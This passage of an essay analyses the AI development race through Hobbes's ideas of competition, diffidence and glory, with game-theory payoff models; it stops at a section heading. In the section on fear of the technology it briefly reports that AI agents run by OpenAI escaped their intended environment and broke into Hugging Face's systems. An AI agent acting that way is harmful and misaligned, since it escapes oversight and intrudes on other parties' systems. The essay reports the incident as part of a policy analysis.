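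More importantly, it is hard to find an input that is vital in the required sense. Compute is the best candidate for a company, because a frontier developer without chips would soon stop being one, but that is much less serious than death. In July 2025 Google hired the chief executive and leading researchers of Windsurf, a start-up that made AI programming tools, in a deal worth $2.4 billion. Another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest a few days later. Windsurf lost its independence, but its investors got money and many of its staff got new jobs. The logic of the table holds only if giving up is the worst possible outcome, and a company's owners can sometimes profit from giving up.

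The other inputs fit the Hobbesian comparison less well. Developers can share most data, and they can train or attract new researchers. The users for whom electricity is vital are mostly households and hospitals, and they don't fight AI companies for it because grid operators and regulators allocate it.

Perhaps the vital good is what the inputs are used to achieve. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. But two companies could both achieve this, unless the first used its advantage to stop the second. Even then, if the winner still had to obey the law, the second company's owners would be in much the same position as Windsurf's.

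Advanced chips are more plausibly vital to states. CTB with Zhou Zhou report that Anthropic warned investors that a war or blockade around Taiwan could disrupt chip supplies for years. If a state without the best AI would be at the mercy of a state that had it, both might see these chips as necessary to their survival. No state is clearly in that position yet. A war over Taiwan's chip factories might also leave them in ruins, so the winner might not get the chips, whereas the winner of Eggers's contest over food gets to eat.

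## Diffidence: fear of a rival's attack and fear of falling behind

A developer that only wants more chips or better researchers can stop once it has them, but one that also distrusts its rivals has a reason to keep going. Hobbes thought distrust could lead people to conquer neighbours they want nothing from, and AI developers often explain their own behaviour in a similar way.

### From distrust to anticipation

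Hobbes's farmer may lose his life or liberty as well as his harvest, because his attackers will probably have joined forces. Once they hold the land, the next group threatens them in the same way. Since neither winning once nor waiting makes anyone safe, anticipation is the most reasonable protection.

Someone who attacks for safety would stop once nobody could threaten him. But people are too nearly equal for him to reach that point, and his neighbours see him growing stronger and can't tell whether he plans to stop. Hobbes writes that people in the state of nature are "judges of the justness of their own fears", so nobody has the authority to tell them that they are overreacting.

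Hobbes argues that even if most people would be content to stay "within modest bounds" and leave each other alone, they have to expand because a few others won't stop. Each conquest makes the conqueror stronger relative to anyone who stays put. To a neighbour, expansion in self-defence looks just like conquest.

The argument holds even if most people are peaceful, as long as each conquest makes the next one easier and defence is weak. If defence were strong, peaceful people could protect themselves without attacking anyone.

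AI developers who fear their rivals speed up rather than try to conquer them. A developer would prefer to go slowly, but it expects a less careful rival to carry on. Success brings the rival revenue, researchers and AI systems that help to build the next model, so the cautious developer would fall further behind every month. It therefore speeds up, which gives its competitors more reason to do the same.

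In Hobbes, anticipation means bringing another person under one's control. By contrast, a company that trains its next model sooner doesn't gain control of its rivals, which lose only their place in the rankings. An attack on a rival's data centres would be anticipation in the full sense, but such attacks are a matter for states.

### Cautious developers who speed up

OpenAI began with this kind of reasoning. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email came out in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and is collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The two men helped to found OpenAI later that year, and according to Fortune (2023), Musk hoped it would be a counterweight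 to Google's dominance in AI.

Anthropic's founders later reasoned about OpenAI much as OpenAI's had about Google. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that they were OpenAI researchers who left because the company's pace alarmed them. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) calls the company's decision to build a technology it considers dangerous a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to those who care less about safety. Musk also left OpenAI, on bad terms, and later started xAI.

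Each of these companies entered the field partly because its founders distrusted a company already there, and each became one more competitor. Anthropic now faces distrust itself, much as Hobbes's invader, having taken a farmer's land, risks being invaded in turn. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

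There are two reasons to be careful with this evidence. Founders who mainly wanted money or fame could give the same explanation, and their companies would behave in much the same way. The premise that AI is coming regardless also deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Every company that joins the race because it believes AI is inevitable makes AI arrive sooner, even if no single company could probably have prevented it.

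*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, provides much broader evidence. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They write that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They add that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" this acceleration. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, but they do not ask for a slowdown now.

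Some signatories added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give people much-needed time, but that no actor is willing to stop alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge, meaning everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. That would help with the problem Hobbes describes, in which people who would like to stay within modest bounds can't recognise each other. The statement shows that rival companies employ many such people, but signing it required little of them and commits none of their employers to anything.

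*Pacing the Frontier* is strong evidence that people inside the companies accept something like the "modest bounds" argument. It is weaker evidence that the argument is correct, because people who work at a fast-moving company and want to stay have a motive to believe that the company would achieve nothing by slowing down alone.

Governments reason in the same way. In June 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he said that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

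Hobbes likewise held that nobody has to disarm if the others refuse to. Bessent's remark takes the refusal for granted.

It hasn't stopped him from negotiating. In November he described a new dialogue on "superintelligence" in which the US and China are to share methods for testing models and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump and President Xi had agreed on the warning system in September. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

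### Whether the feared rival is racing

Bessent's argument depends on what China would do, which some researchers think he and many other Americans misunderstand. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argued in 2025 that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. He writes that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the strong version of the story comes almost entirely from the West. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes this passage at length.

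In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. Its top leaders haven't made AGI a national priority, and seem more interested in spreading AI through the economy. Transformer gives further evidence from May 2026:

- China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.
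- The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention general AI, but only to say that the country will explore ways to develop it.
- The government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a national AGI project would need.
- Zhipu, one of the more ambitious Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still found that China did not appear set on racing to superintelligence. It also notes that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which would be strange if the government consistently believed that everything depended on staying ahead.

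Critics add that the people who promote the race often profit from it. Transformer reports that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill on AI safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led the United States to sacrifice domestic regulation.

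American officials have also drawn opposite conclusions from the same fear. The Biden administration tried to beat China by denying it advanced chips. Trump's adviser David Sacks argued that America wins if Chinese AI runs on American chips. These positions can't both be right, which suggests that officials sometimes use the race to justify policies they favour for other reasons.

The critics make a good case about the Chinese government's published plans and visible spending. Their case is weaker on what the government might be doing in secret, since a government quietly pursuing AGI could still publish plans about factories and hospitals. The Chinese government's intentions could also change quickly, and several heads of Chinese AI companies already say they are pursuing AGI.

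Even if the critics are right, the comparison with Hobbes still holds, because people in his state of nature attack on suspicion. If American officials wrongly believe that China is racing, they will race, and Chinese officials will then be right to think that the United States is racing. Something like this may already have started. In summer 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan whose first line describes a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails, according to Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who was there.

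Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the AI race a dangerous fiction that could become self-fulfilling, which nearly describes diffidence. He and Hobbes would disagree about the remedy. If the distrust rests on a mistake, better information about China could reduce it, whereas Hobbes thought that only a common power could give people enough assurance.

The critics also accept that the companies are racing. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, American companies are racing each other to AGI and justify this by pointing to the possibility of Chinese AGI. If this is right, diffidence explains the behaviour of companies better than that of states. Ferguson thinks that both companies and states are racing, so he disagrees with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke only about the states.

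Other sceptics accept that companies compete but doubt that competition adds much danger. People who build AI would suffer from an AI disaster along with everyone else, so they have good reason to be careful. Export controls and tariffs also slow AI down, as future regulation might. On this view, the pace companies choose may be close to the best pace for society.

These sceptics proposed a fair test. If developers wanted everyone to slow down but felt unable to do so alone, they would lobby for limits on the whole field while going as fast as they could in the meantime. The sceptics saw no such lobbying at the time, but the evidence is now mixed. In addition to the statement by employees, there is Amodei's call in September 2026 for companies to slow frontier development. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed him.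 But Transformer describes a political fund, launched by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that raised more than $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda".

The point about shared danger is also weaker than it looks. An executive who risks everyone's life also risks his own and probably those of people he loves, but he has no selfish reason to consider the other eight billion people, and his company would keep much of the profit if the risk paid off.

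### Fear of death, of losing and of the technology

People who say that fear drives the AI race may mean fear of death, fear of falling behind or fear of AI itself. These fears have different effects, and only fear of death has the role that Hobbes gave to fear.

Hobbes calls fear of violent death the worst feature of the state of nature, but he also lists it first among the passions that incline people to peace. People who fear for their lives have reason to strike first if they can't trust their neighbours, but they also have reason to make peace if they see a credible way to end the danger.

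*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a time when the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war. The danger of that war then pushed the American and Soviet governments into a settlement, and a year later they set up a direct line between their capitals. Nothing comparable happens between AI companies, because people at Anthropic, for example, do not fear a lethal attack by OpenAI.

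AI developers who fear falling behind fear losing revenue, staff or influence, whereas Hobbes's farmer would be lucky to survive a rival's attack. The losers in AI survive and often get another chance. Musk lost his influence over OpenAI and now owns a competitor. Two other OpenAI co-founders have also moved on, Ilya Sutskever to run his own company, Safe Superintelligence, and Schulman to Thinking Machines.

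Falling behind is less serious than being killed, so companies that fear it have less reason to act desperately, but also less reason to agree to a truce. A truce removes the fear of death because both sides live. It does much less to relieve the fear of falling behind, because only one company can lead, and an agreement to slow down would probably favor whichever company was leading when it began.

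Politicians often talk as if falling behind would be fatal. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that Bessent said in September there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins. *Against racing to AGI* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that the free world's survival will be at stake in the race. Both men would be right if the winner could permanently dominate the loser.

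China's experience suggests that being behind is not fatal in itself. Its models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and China still governs itself, trades with the world and trains new models. Bessent may mean a much larger lead than anyone has had so far, but then his warning depends on a future breakthrough, and it doesn't follow that a country has to be ahead at every moment before then.

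Fear of the technology differs from fear of a rival because the technology threatens the winner as much as the loser. Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. According to Curi and colleagues, he said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

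If AI killed everyone, Anthropic's staff would gain nothing from finishing ahead of OpenAI. Anticipation makes sense against a human rival, because mastering him removes the danger, but not against a danger that grows when people hurry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing leaves less time to solve alignment, diverts money and effort from safety research, and makes it harder for countries to cooperate on that research.

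### Why fear of the technology has not stopped the race

AI developers are still racing, even though an AI that escaped human control could threaten everyone and they all have an interest in avoiding it. Fear of the technology might be expected to lead to peace more easily than fear of death does in Hobbes's war, where each person is a threat to the others and some may gain from fighting.

One reason is that a developer that slows down bears the whole disadvantage itself but shares the reduction in danger with everyone else. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers create a 10% chance of catastrophe, which would fall to 5% if they all slowed down. If each contributes equally to that reduction, one that slows down alone lowers the chance only to 9%. Even this may be optimistic, because the risk hardly changes if another developer builds the same dangerous system a few months later,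 and it rises if that developer is more careless.

The danger is also uncertain and may be some way off. A risk of 10% over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1% a year and less than one in a thousand in any month. Hubinger's risk would probably not be spread evenly, since it depends on when superintelligence arrives, but this makes it even easier to believe that the next model will not be the dangerous one. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI were so close in September that the leader could easily have lost its place by pausing for a month.

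Hobbes wrote that people naturally choose a danger of death over "certain and present death", which is a sensible choice. Developers who share Hubinger's estimate and race anyway are accepting a danger of death to avoid losing customers. That is much harder to defend unless they think their own restraint would make no difference.

People also disagree about whether the danger from AI is real, whereas everyone in Hobbes's state of nature knows that other people are dangerous. In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that his concerns might turn out to be moot and that there was some chance the sceptics were right. He thought much stronger government action would need stronger evidence of imminent danger than anyone had. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Bessent criticised AI "alarmism" in October, although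 International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) notes that he also accepted the case for safe development and more cooperation with China.

In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes names two fears that might make people keep their promises, the fear of invisible spirits and the fear of other people. He says that spirits have the greater power, but that people are usually more afraid of each other. The comparison fits AI developers well, and it doesn't require the danger from AI to be imaginary. A rival's next product is visible and will arrive soon, while a superintelligence that nobody can control is neither visible nor certain to arrive, so developers may worry more about the product even if they think the superintelligence would be far worse.

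Fear also gets less support from other passions in AI than it does in Hobbes. He lists two passions besides the fear of death that incline people to peace: the desire for the things that make life comfortable, and the hope of getting them by hard work. War prevents people from getting these things, so those who want them also want peace. In AI, these passions favour the race, because anyone who expects enormous benefits from the technology has a reason to want them sooner. In his comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Sutskever supports building the tools to slow down, but he also looks forward to such benefits, from curing diseases to understanding the cosmos.

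Fear of the technology can also become a reason to race. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may conclude that the most careful developer has to build it first, which is essentially Anthropic's bet. The bet may be right if one developer is much more careful than the rest. But Hobbes observed that people "will hardly believe there be many so wise as themselves". If several developers each think they are the careful one, their sincere fear of AI can make them all speed up.

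States could reason the same way. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI (Hubinger's estimate is already that high) rather than lag behind a rival.

Fear of the technology has still had some effect, most clearly after an accident. In August 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Curi and colleagues report that OpenAI then paused parts of its work on frontier models. A few days after OpenAI released its next model, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

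Fear of the technology was probably not OpenAI's only motive, since it may also have worried about its reputation and lawsuits. But by then the danger was recent and specific, and nobody could dismiss it as speculation, which made it more like the dangers Hobbes had in mind. A few more accidents of this size might persuade developers to slow down together, but counting on that would be risky, because the first accident that convinces everyone might be too large to recover from.

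## Glory: reputation and rank as motives

A developer that races out of fear could stop if its rivals were no longer dangerous, but someone who races for glory would carry on because they enjoy ranking above other people.

Hobbes defines glory as joy that comes from imagining one's own power and ability. He calls it confidence if it rests on what the person has done, and vainglory if it rests on flattery or make-believe. Glory drives people who love conquest, but also people who fight over "trifles, as a word, a smile, a different opinion", because they want others to value them as highly as they value themselves. They may even fight over an insult to their family, profession or nation.

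Rank differs from wealth and safety in that only one person can be first. Hobbes writes that man enjoys comparing himself with others and "can relish nothing but what is eminent". He gives this as one reason people, unlike bees and ants, can't live together peacefully without a government.

### Reputation as a tool

People also seek a good reputation as a means to gain or safety. Hobbes wrote that "reputation of power is power", since it attracts people who need protection. An AI company's reputation attracts investors, recruits and partners. In the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, argued for announcing $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, so that OpenAI wouldn't sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook. Two weeks later he wrote that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent.

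Hobbes's insulted man takes revenge on the person who slighted him partly so that others will learn from the example. Schaefer and Sohn (2021) argue in *Unravelling into war* that modest people also care about their reputation, because looking weak invites attack and looking strong attracts allies.

A boast meant to attract recruits looks much the same from outside as one meant to win admiration. It would be better evidence of glory if someone gave up something valuable for rank that brought no other return. Such cases are rare, because rank nearly always brings some other return. Duels come close, since Hobbes thought many of them began with rash words and a fear of disgrace. In June 2023 Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly agreed to a cage fight, but their quarrel was about social media rather than AI, and the fight never happened.

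Hobbes also observed that some kings want fame from new conquests once they have secured their power. If he was right, glory should be easiest to see as a motive in people who already have more money and safety than they can use, as several heads of AI companies do.

### Musk and Altman

The fullest evidence about the motives of AI company leaders comes from Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Their quarrel began in 2017, when OpenAI needed more money and its founders discussed turning it into a for-profit company. Fortune (2025) describes a fight over who would control it and how it would raise funds.

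On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman. They said that Musk had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he also said he hated the job. They told Altman that they didn't understand why the title mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons had changed. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying.

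Musk's proposal to become OpenAI's chief executive is the closest the emails come to showing someone make a sacrifice for rank. The proposal already gave him initial control through shares and board seats, so the title would mainly have made his control visible, and he would have had to do a job he disliked. But the account comes from people who were negotiating against him, and a famous chief executive might have helped OpenAI raise money. Musk also gave a different reason for ending the talks. He didn't want to be a fool who paid for somebody else's start-up, which could be a worry about his money, his pride or both.

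Pride was involved later, at least on Altman's side. In texts from February 2023, published in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026), Altman called Musk his hero and said that Musk's public attacks on OpenAI really hurt. Musk apologised, but said that civilisation's fate was at stake. Altman agreed about the stakes and said it wasn't clear how attacking OpenAI on Twitter helped. In February 2025, when Musk led a bid to buy OpenAI's assets for $97.4 billion, Altman publicly offered to buy Twitter for a tenth of that, and Musk called him a swindler.

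The lawsuit is weaker evidence of glory as a motive, because winning could have brought other benefits. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* reports that Musk sought about $134 billion and an order blocking OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, either of which would have badly damaged a competitor of xAI. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit a tactic to slow a rival, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, and Musk denied it. Musk alleged that Altman and Brockman had exploited his altruism to get him to fund OpenAI, according to a summary by the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025).

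Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the jury hear about xAI, writing in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) that Musk's "credibility and potential financial incentives are directly at issue". Even private notes left the founders' motives uncertain. *ChatGPT Is Eating the World* (2026) reports that she thought Brockman's notes about Musk could be read in several ways, one of which would support Musk's claim of fraud, which he dropped shortly before the trial.

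In May 2026, after a three-week trial, the advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the judge agreed and dismissed the case. The jury therefore never ruled on the merits of his complaint (Fortune, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury also did not consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business.

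The court documents probably understate the role of glory. Musk's claims concerned a charity and unjust profits, and OpenAI's reply concerned competition, so neither side had much to gain by proving that the other was vain. There is better evidence outside the courtroom. In February 2026 Altman wrote that he was excited to get Musk under oath and called it "Christmas in April" (Gairola, 2026, *The Idea Of Elon Musk 'Under Oath' Excites Sam Altman*). He seems to have gained only pleasure from the post, though he gave up almost nothing by writing it.

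Musk's companies have sued OpenAI in other cases too. The South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed a claim in June because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced an engineer to steal trade secrets. AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026) describes another suit, against both Apple and OpenAI, in which Musk settled with Apple. The repeated lawsuits could reflect either a grudge or a belief that OpenAI was cheating.

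Hobbes calls grief at a competitor's success "emulation" when it comes with an effort to match the competitor, and "envy" when it comes with an effort to hinder him. Musk has made both kinds of effort, by building xAI and by trying to block OpenAI's conversion. But people also do these things for money or on principle, and the documents can't establish that he felt any grief.

### Firsts, rankings and national dominance

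The race to be first to a mathematical result is close to a pure contest for rank, since the result is equally true whoever gets it. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the company had waited, as the organisers had asked, so that the students could receive their acclaim first. OpenAI said it had waited until the closing ceremony, as an organiser had requested.

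Two days made no difference to what either model could do, but they did affect the headlines, and headlines attract recruits and investors. The episode shows that both companies cared about credit, but it doesn't show why they cared.

Glory seemed a more likely motive in an argument that October. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only found solutions that other people had already published. (AI models have since solved some of Erdős's problems themselves.) Hassabis replied that this was embarrassing, and Weil deleted the post. Hobbes called laughter "sudden glory", which people feel when they notice a defect in someone else and applaud themselves by comparison. Hassabis may have felt some of that, or he may just have wanted to correct a false claim about his field.

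Benchmark rankings give companies a reason to exaggerate. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered a special version tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public later ranked about thirtieth. Hobbes describes one kind of vainglory as "feigning or supposing of abilities in ourselves, which we know are not", and Meta's entry looks like an example of feigning. But a high ranking also persuades programmers to try a model, so ordinary advertising explains the episode just as well.

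Governments talk about rank more openly than companies do. A January 2025 executive order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". But the stated purpose of that dominance is to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, so it is, at least officially, a means to gain and safety.

The administration's AI plan compares the contest to the space race, which is the best precedent for a country paying heavily for prestige. In November 1962, President Kennedy told the head of NASA that he wasn't that interested in space, and that the reason for spending so much was to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. But he hoped winning would strengthen America's position in the Cold War as well as impress other countries.

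The evidence that the United States is paying for prestige in AI is weaker. Most of the money comes from companies that expect to earn it back. Talk of dominance shows that officials expect national pride to appeal to voters, but it doesn't show how much pride affects their decisions.

### How trust can unravel without lovers of conquest

Hobbes's argument may depend less on glory than it seems to. Schaefer and Sohn model a population in which people care how their holdings compare with others' but can't see how much anyone else cares. In their model, conflict follows even if nobody loves conquest.

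In the model, two strangers meet and each chooses whether to cooperate or attack. They get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets $3 and the other gets nothing. The dollars can stand for anything people fight over, including safety and honour. For everyone except lovers of conquest, satisfaction depends on the dollars and on the gap between the two people:

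satisfaction = own dollars − m × gap

Here *m* measures modesty. People with an *m* of zero care only about their own dollars. Those with a positive *m* hate to fall behind but are also uneasy about getting too far ahead. Lovers of conquest have a negative *m* and enjoy being ahead.

Attacking someone who cooperates is worth 3 − 3*m*, while cooperating with them is worth 2. Anyone whose *m* is below one third therefore attacks, whatever the other person does. Everyone else cooperates if they think the probability that the other person will cooperate is at least 1/2 + 1/(6*m*), which is 83% for an *m* of 0.5 and 67% for an *m* of 1.

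Suppose that modesty is spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, so nobody loves conquest. People know this spread but not the modesty of the person they meet. They can then reason as follows:

1. One sixth of people have an *m* below one third and will attack. The chance of meeting someone who cooperates is therefore at most 83%.
2. People with an *m* below 0.5 need better odds than that, so they will attack too. At most 62.5% of people are left to cooperate.
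3. Even the most modest people need odds of 67%, so everybody attacks.

All of this happens in people's minds before anyone attacks. About 69% of pairs could cooperate if they could see each other's modesty, so most of the damage comes from not knowing whether the other person is modest.

The result depends on how modesty is spread among people. Some cooperation can survive if enough of them care strongly about equality. The model also assumes that everyone is rational and knows that everyone else is. It describes a single meeting between strangers, whereas the heads of AI companies have known each other for years.

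A further problem with applying the model to AI is that the model's modest people will give up a dollar to avoid getting too far ahead, and few AI developers seem to have that worry. OpenAI's founders at least professed it in a draft of their launch announcement, which said that the power of digital intelligence should not be "overly concentrated".

Their negotiations in 2017 failed much as we would expect from the model. Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but Sutskever and Brockman no longer trusted him to give up control. They told Altman, "we don't understand your cost function", meaning they couldn't tell how he weighed different outcomes. The talks collapsed that day. These were colleagues with a shared mission, so rival companies and governments probably find it even harder to judge each other's motives.

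### When only first place pays

People can also care intensely about rank without being vain. Suppose the first company to build AGI will earn $100 billion and the second will earn nothing. If both companies then improve their systems equally, neither becomes more likely to win the money. Each cares only about its position relative to the other, even if its owners don't care about being admired.

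One way to test whether two competing companies want money or glory would be to offer them a guaranteed equal share. A company that wanted money should usually prefer a certain $50 billion to an even chance of $100 billion, especially since it would also save the cost of racing. Someone who wanted glory might refuse, because sharing first place wouldn't put them above their rival.

So far, AI companies have done quite well commercially without staying in first place. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have repeatedly overtaken one another, and all three still have customers. Caring much more about rank than this record justifies is rational only if the rewards for being first will grow, perhaps because the first company to automate AI research could shut the others out. Many people in the industry believe something like this, and they may be right, but the belief is also convenient for anyone who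 simply likes to win, because it justifies competing for first place.

Vanity can cause conflict even among people who only want the prize. Hobbes thought that well-grounded confidence leads people to attempt things, whereas vainglory mostly does not. In a race already under way, however, the vainglorious may refuse to settle. If two equal rivals each think they have a 70% chance of winning, each may want about 70% of the prize before agreeing to stop, and they cannot both get that much.

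## What kind of game the race is

Two developers who both dislike a race may still end up in one, and how to stop it depends on why they are racing. If each would race even when certain that the other was holding back, they will stop only if something changes what they gain or lose by racing. Good evidence of each other's restraint may be enough if each would gladly hold back once it was sure the other would too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, distinguishes these cases, and scholars have used it since the 1960s to argue about which one Hobbes was describing.

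### Rival readings of Hobbes

The two best-known readings differ only in which of two outcomes a person likes best. The numbers below are illustrative, and higher is better.

| Outcome for one person | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks while the other holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both attack | 2 | 2 |
| Holds back while the other attacks | 0 | 0 |

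John Rawls called Hobbes's state of nature the classic example of a prisoner's dilemma, and David Gauthier compared it to the problem of disarmament between countries. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by attacking, whatever the other does. For example, attacking might bring 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other attacks. Both therefore attack and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back.

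This reading leaves out fear as a motive. Hobbes's modest people attack because they can't trust their neighbours, but in a prisoner's dilemma people attack even those they trust completely. Schaefer and Sohn add that the game gives everyone the same preferences, whereas Hobbes thought that only some people love conquest.

Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton supposed instead that the same people play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, so someone who attacks may suffer for it later. Kavka pointed out that attacking also shows everyone else who is most dangerous and whom to deal with first.

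Repetition changes little if everyone knows which meeting will be the last. Nobody has a reason to behave well in that one, so nobody has a reason to in the one before it, and so on back to the start. If there is no known end, patient people can keep the peace or stay at war, and we can't predict which from the game alone. Hampton explained war by arguing that some people are too shortsighted to see that they are in a long game, but Hobbes calls anticipation reasonable and nowhere blames the war on fools.

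Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, argues that even farsighted people would fight because they can't be sure others will hold back. In an assurance game, each player does best to hold back if the other holds back, and to attack if the other attacks. Moehler's evidence is that Hobbes has one law of nature requiring people to give up their right to everything if others will, and a separate law requiring them to keep their agreements. On this reading, people in the state of nature only need assurance that others will also give up this right, and the temptation to cheat becomes a problem once they have founded a society.

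This captures the fear, but it leaves out people who love conquest, whom Hobbes plainly includes. It also doesn't establish that there will be war, because peace is a stable outcome of an assurance game, and people who can talk to each other, or act one after the other, should often be able to reach it.

Kavka sketched another reading in an unpublished 1989 manuscript. It includes both "dominators", who have the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma, and "moderates", who have those of the assurance game. When a moderate meets a dominator, the payoffs are as follows, with the moderate's first.

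| | Dominator holds back | Dominator attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate holds back** | 4, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Moderate attacks** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The dominator attacks whatever the moderate does, so the moderate does better to attack too. Moehler objects that this reasoning covers only meetings between a dominator and a moderate and leaves out meetings between two moderates. The moderate in Hobbes's account has a harder problem because he does not know which kind of person he is meeting.

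Chung (2015), in *Hobbes's State of Nature*, treats this ignorance as the main cause of the war. In Chung's model, nobody knows what type of person they are facing, so everyone may end up fighting even though most people would strictly prefer peace. How much people value their own lives is central to the result, presumably because those who value life highly have the most to lose by trusting the wrong stranger.

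### How much trust pacing requires

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or to pace, meaning to slow down so that safety work can keep up. Each developer's favorite outcome is that both pace. Payoffs are listed with A's first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will pace. Pacing is then worth 4*p* to A, since A gets nothing if B races. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, so A should pace only if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to pace. Moehler uses different numbers for Hobbes's people, but they happen to give the same threshold.

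If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will pace, A's expected payoff is 2.4 from pacing and 2.6 from racing. A will therefore race, even though it would prefer that both pace and thinks B probably will.

The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If pacing alone brings −4 instead of 0, A needs to be 86% sure that B will pace. If joint pacing is worth 10 instead of 4, 22% is enough. So calling the AI race an assurance game isn't very informative unless one also specifies how bad it would be to pace alone and how good it would be to pace together.

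### How a few determined racers can make everyone race

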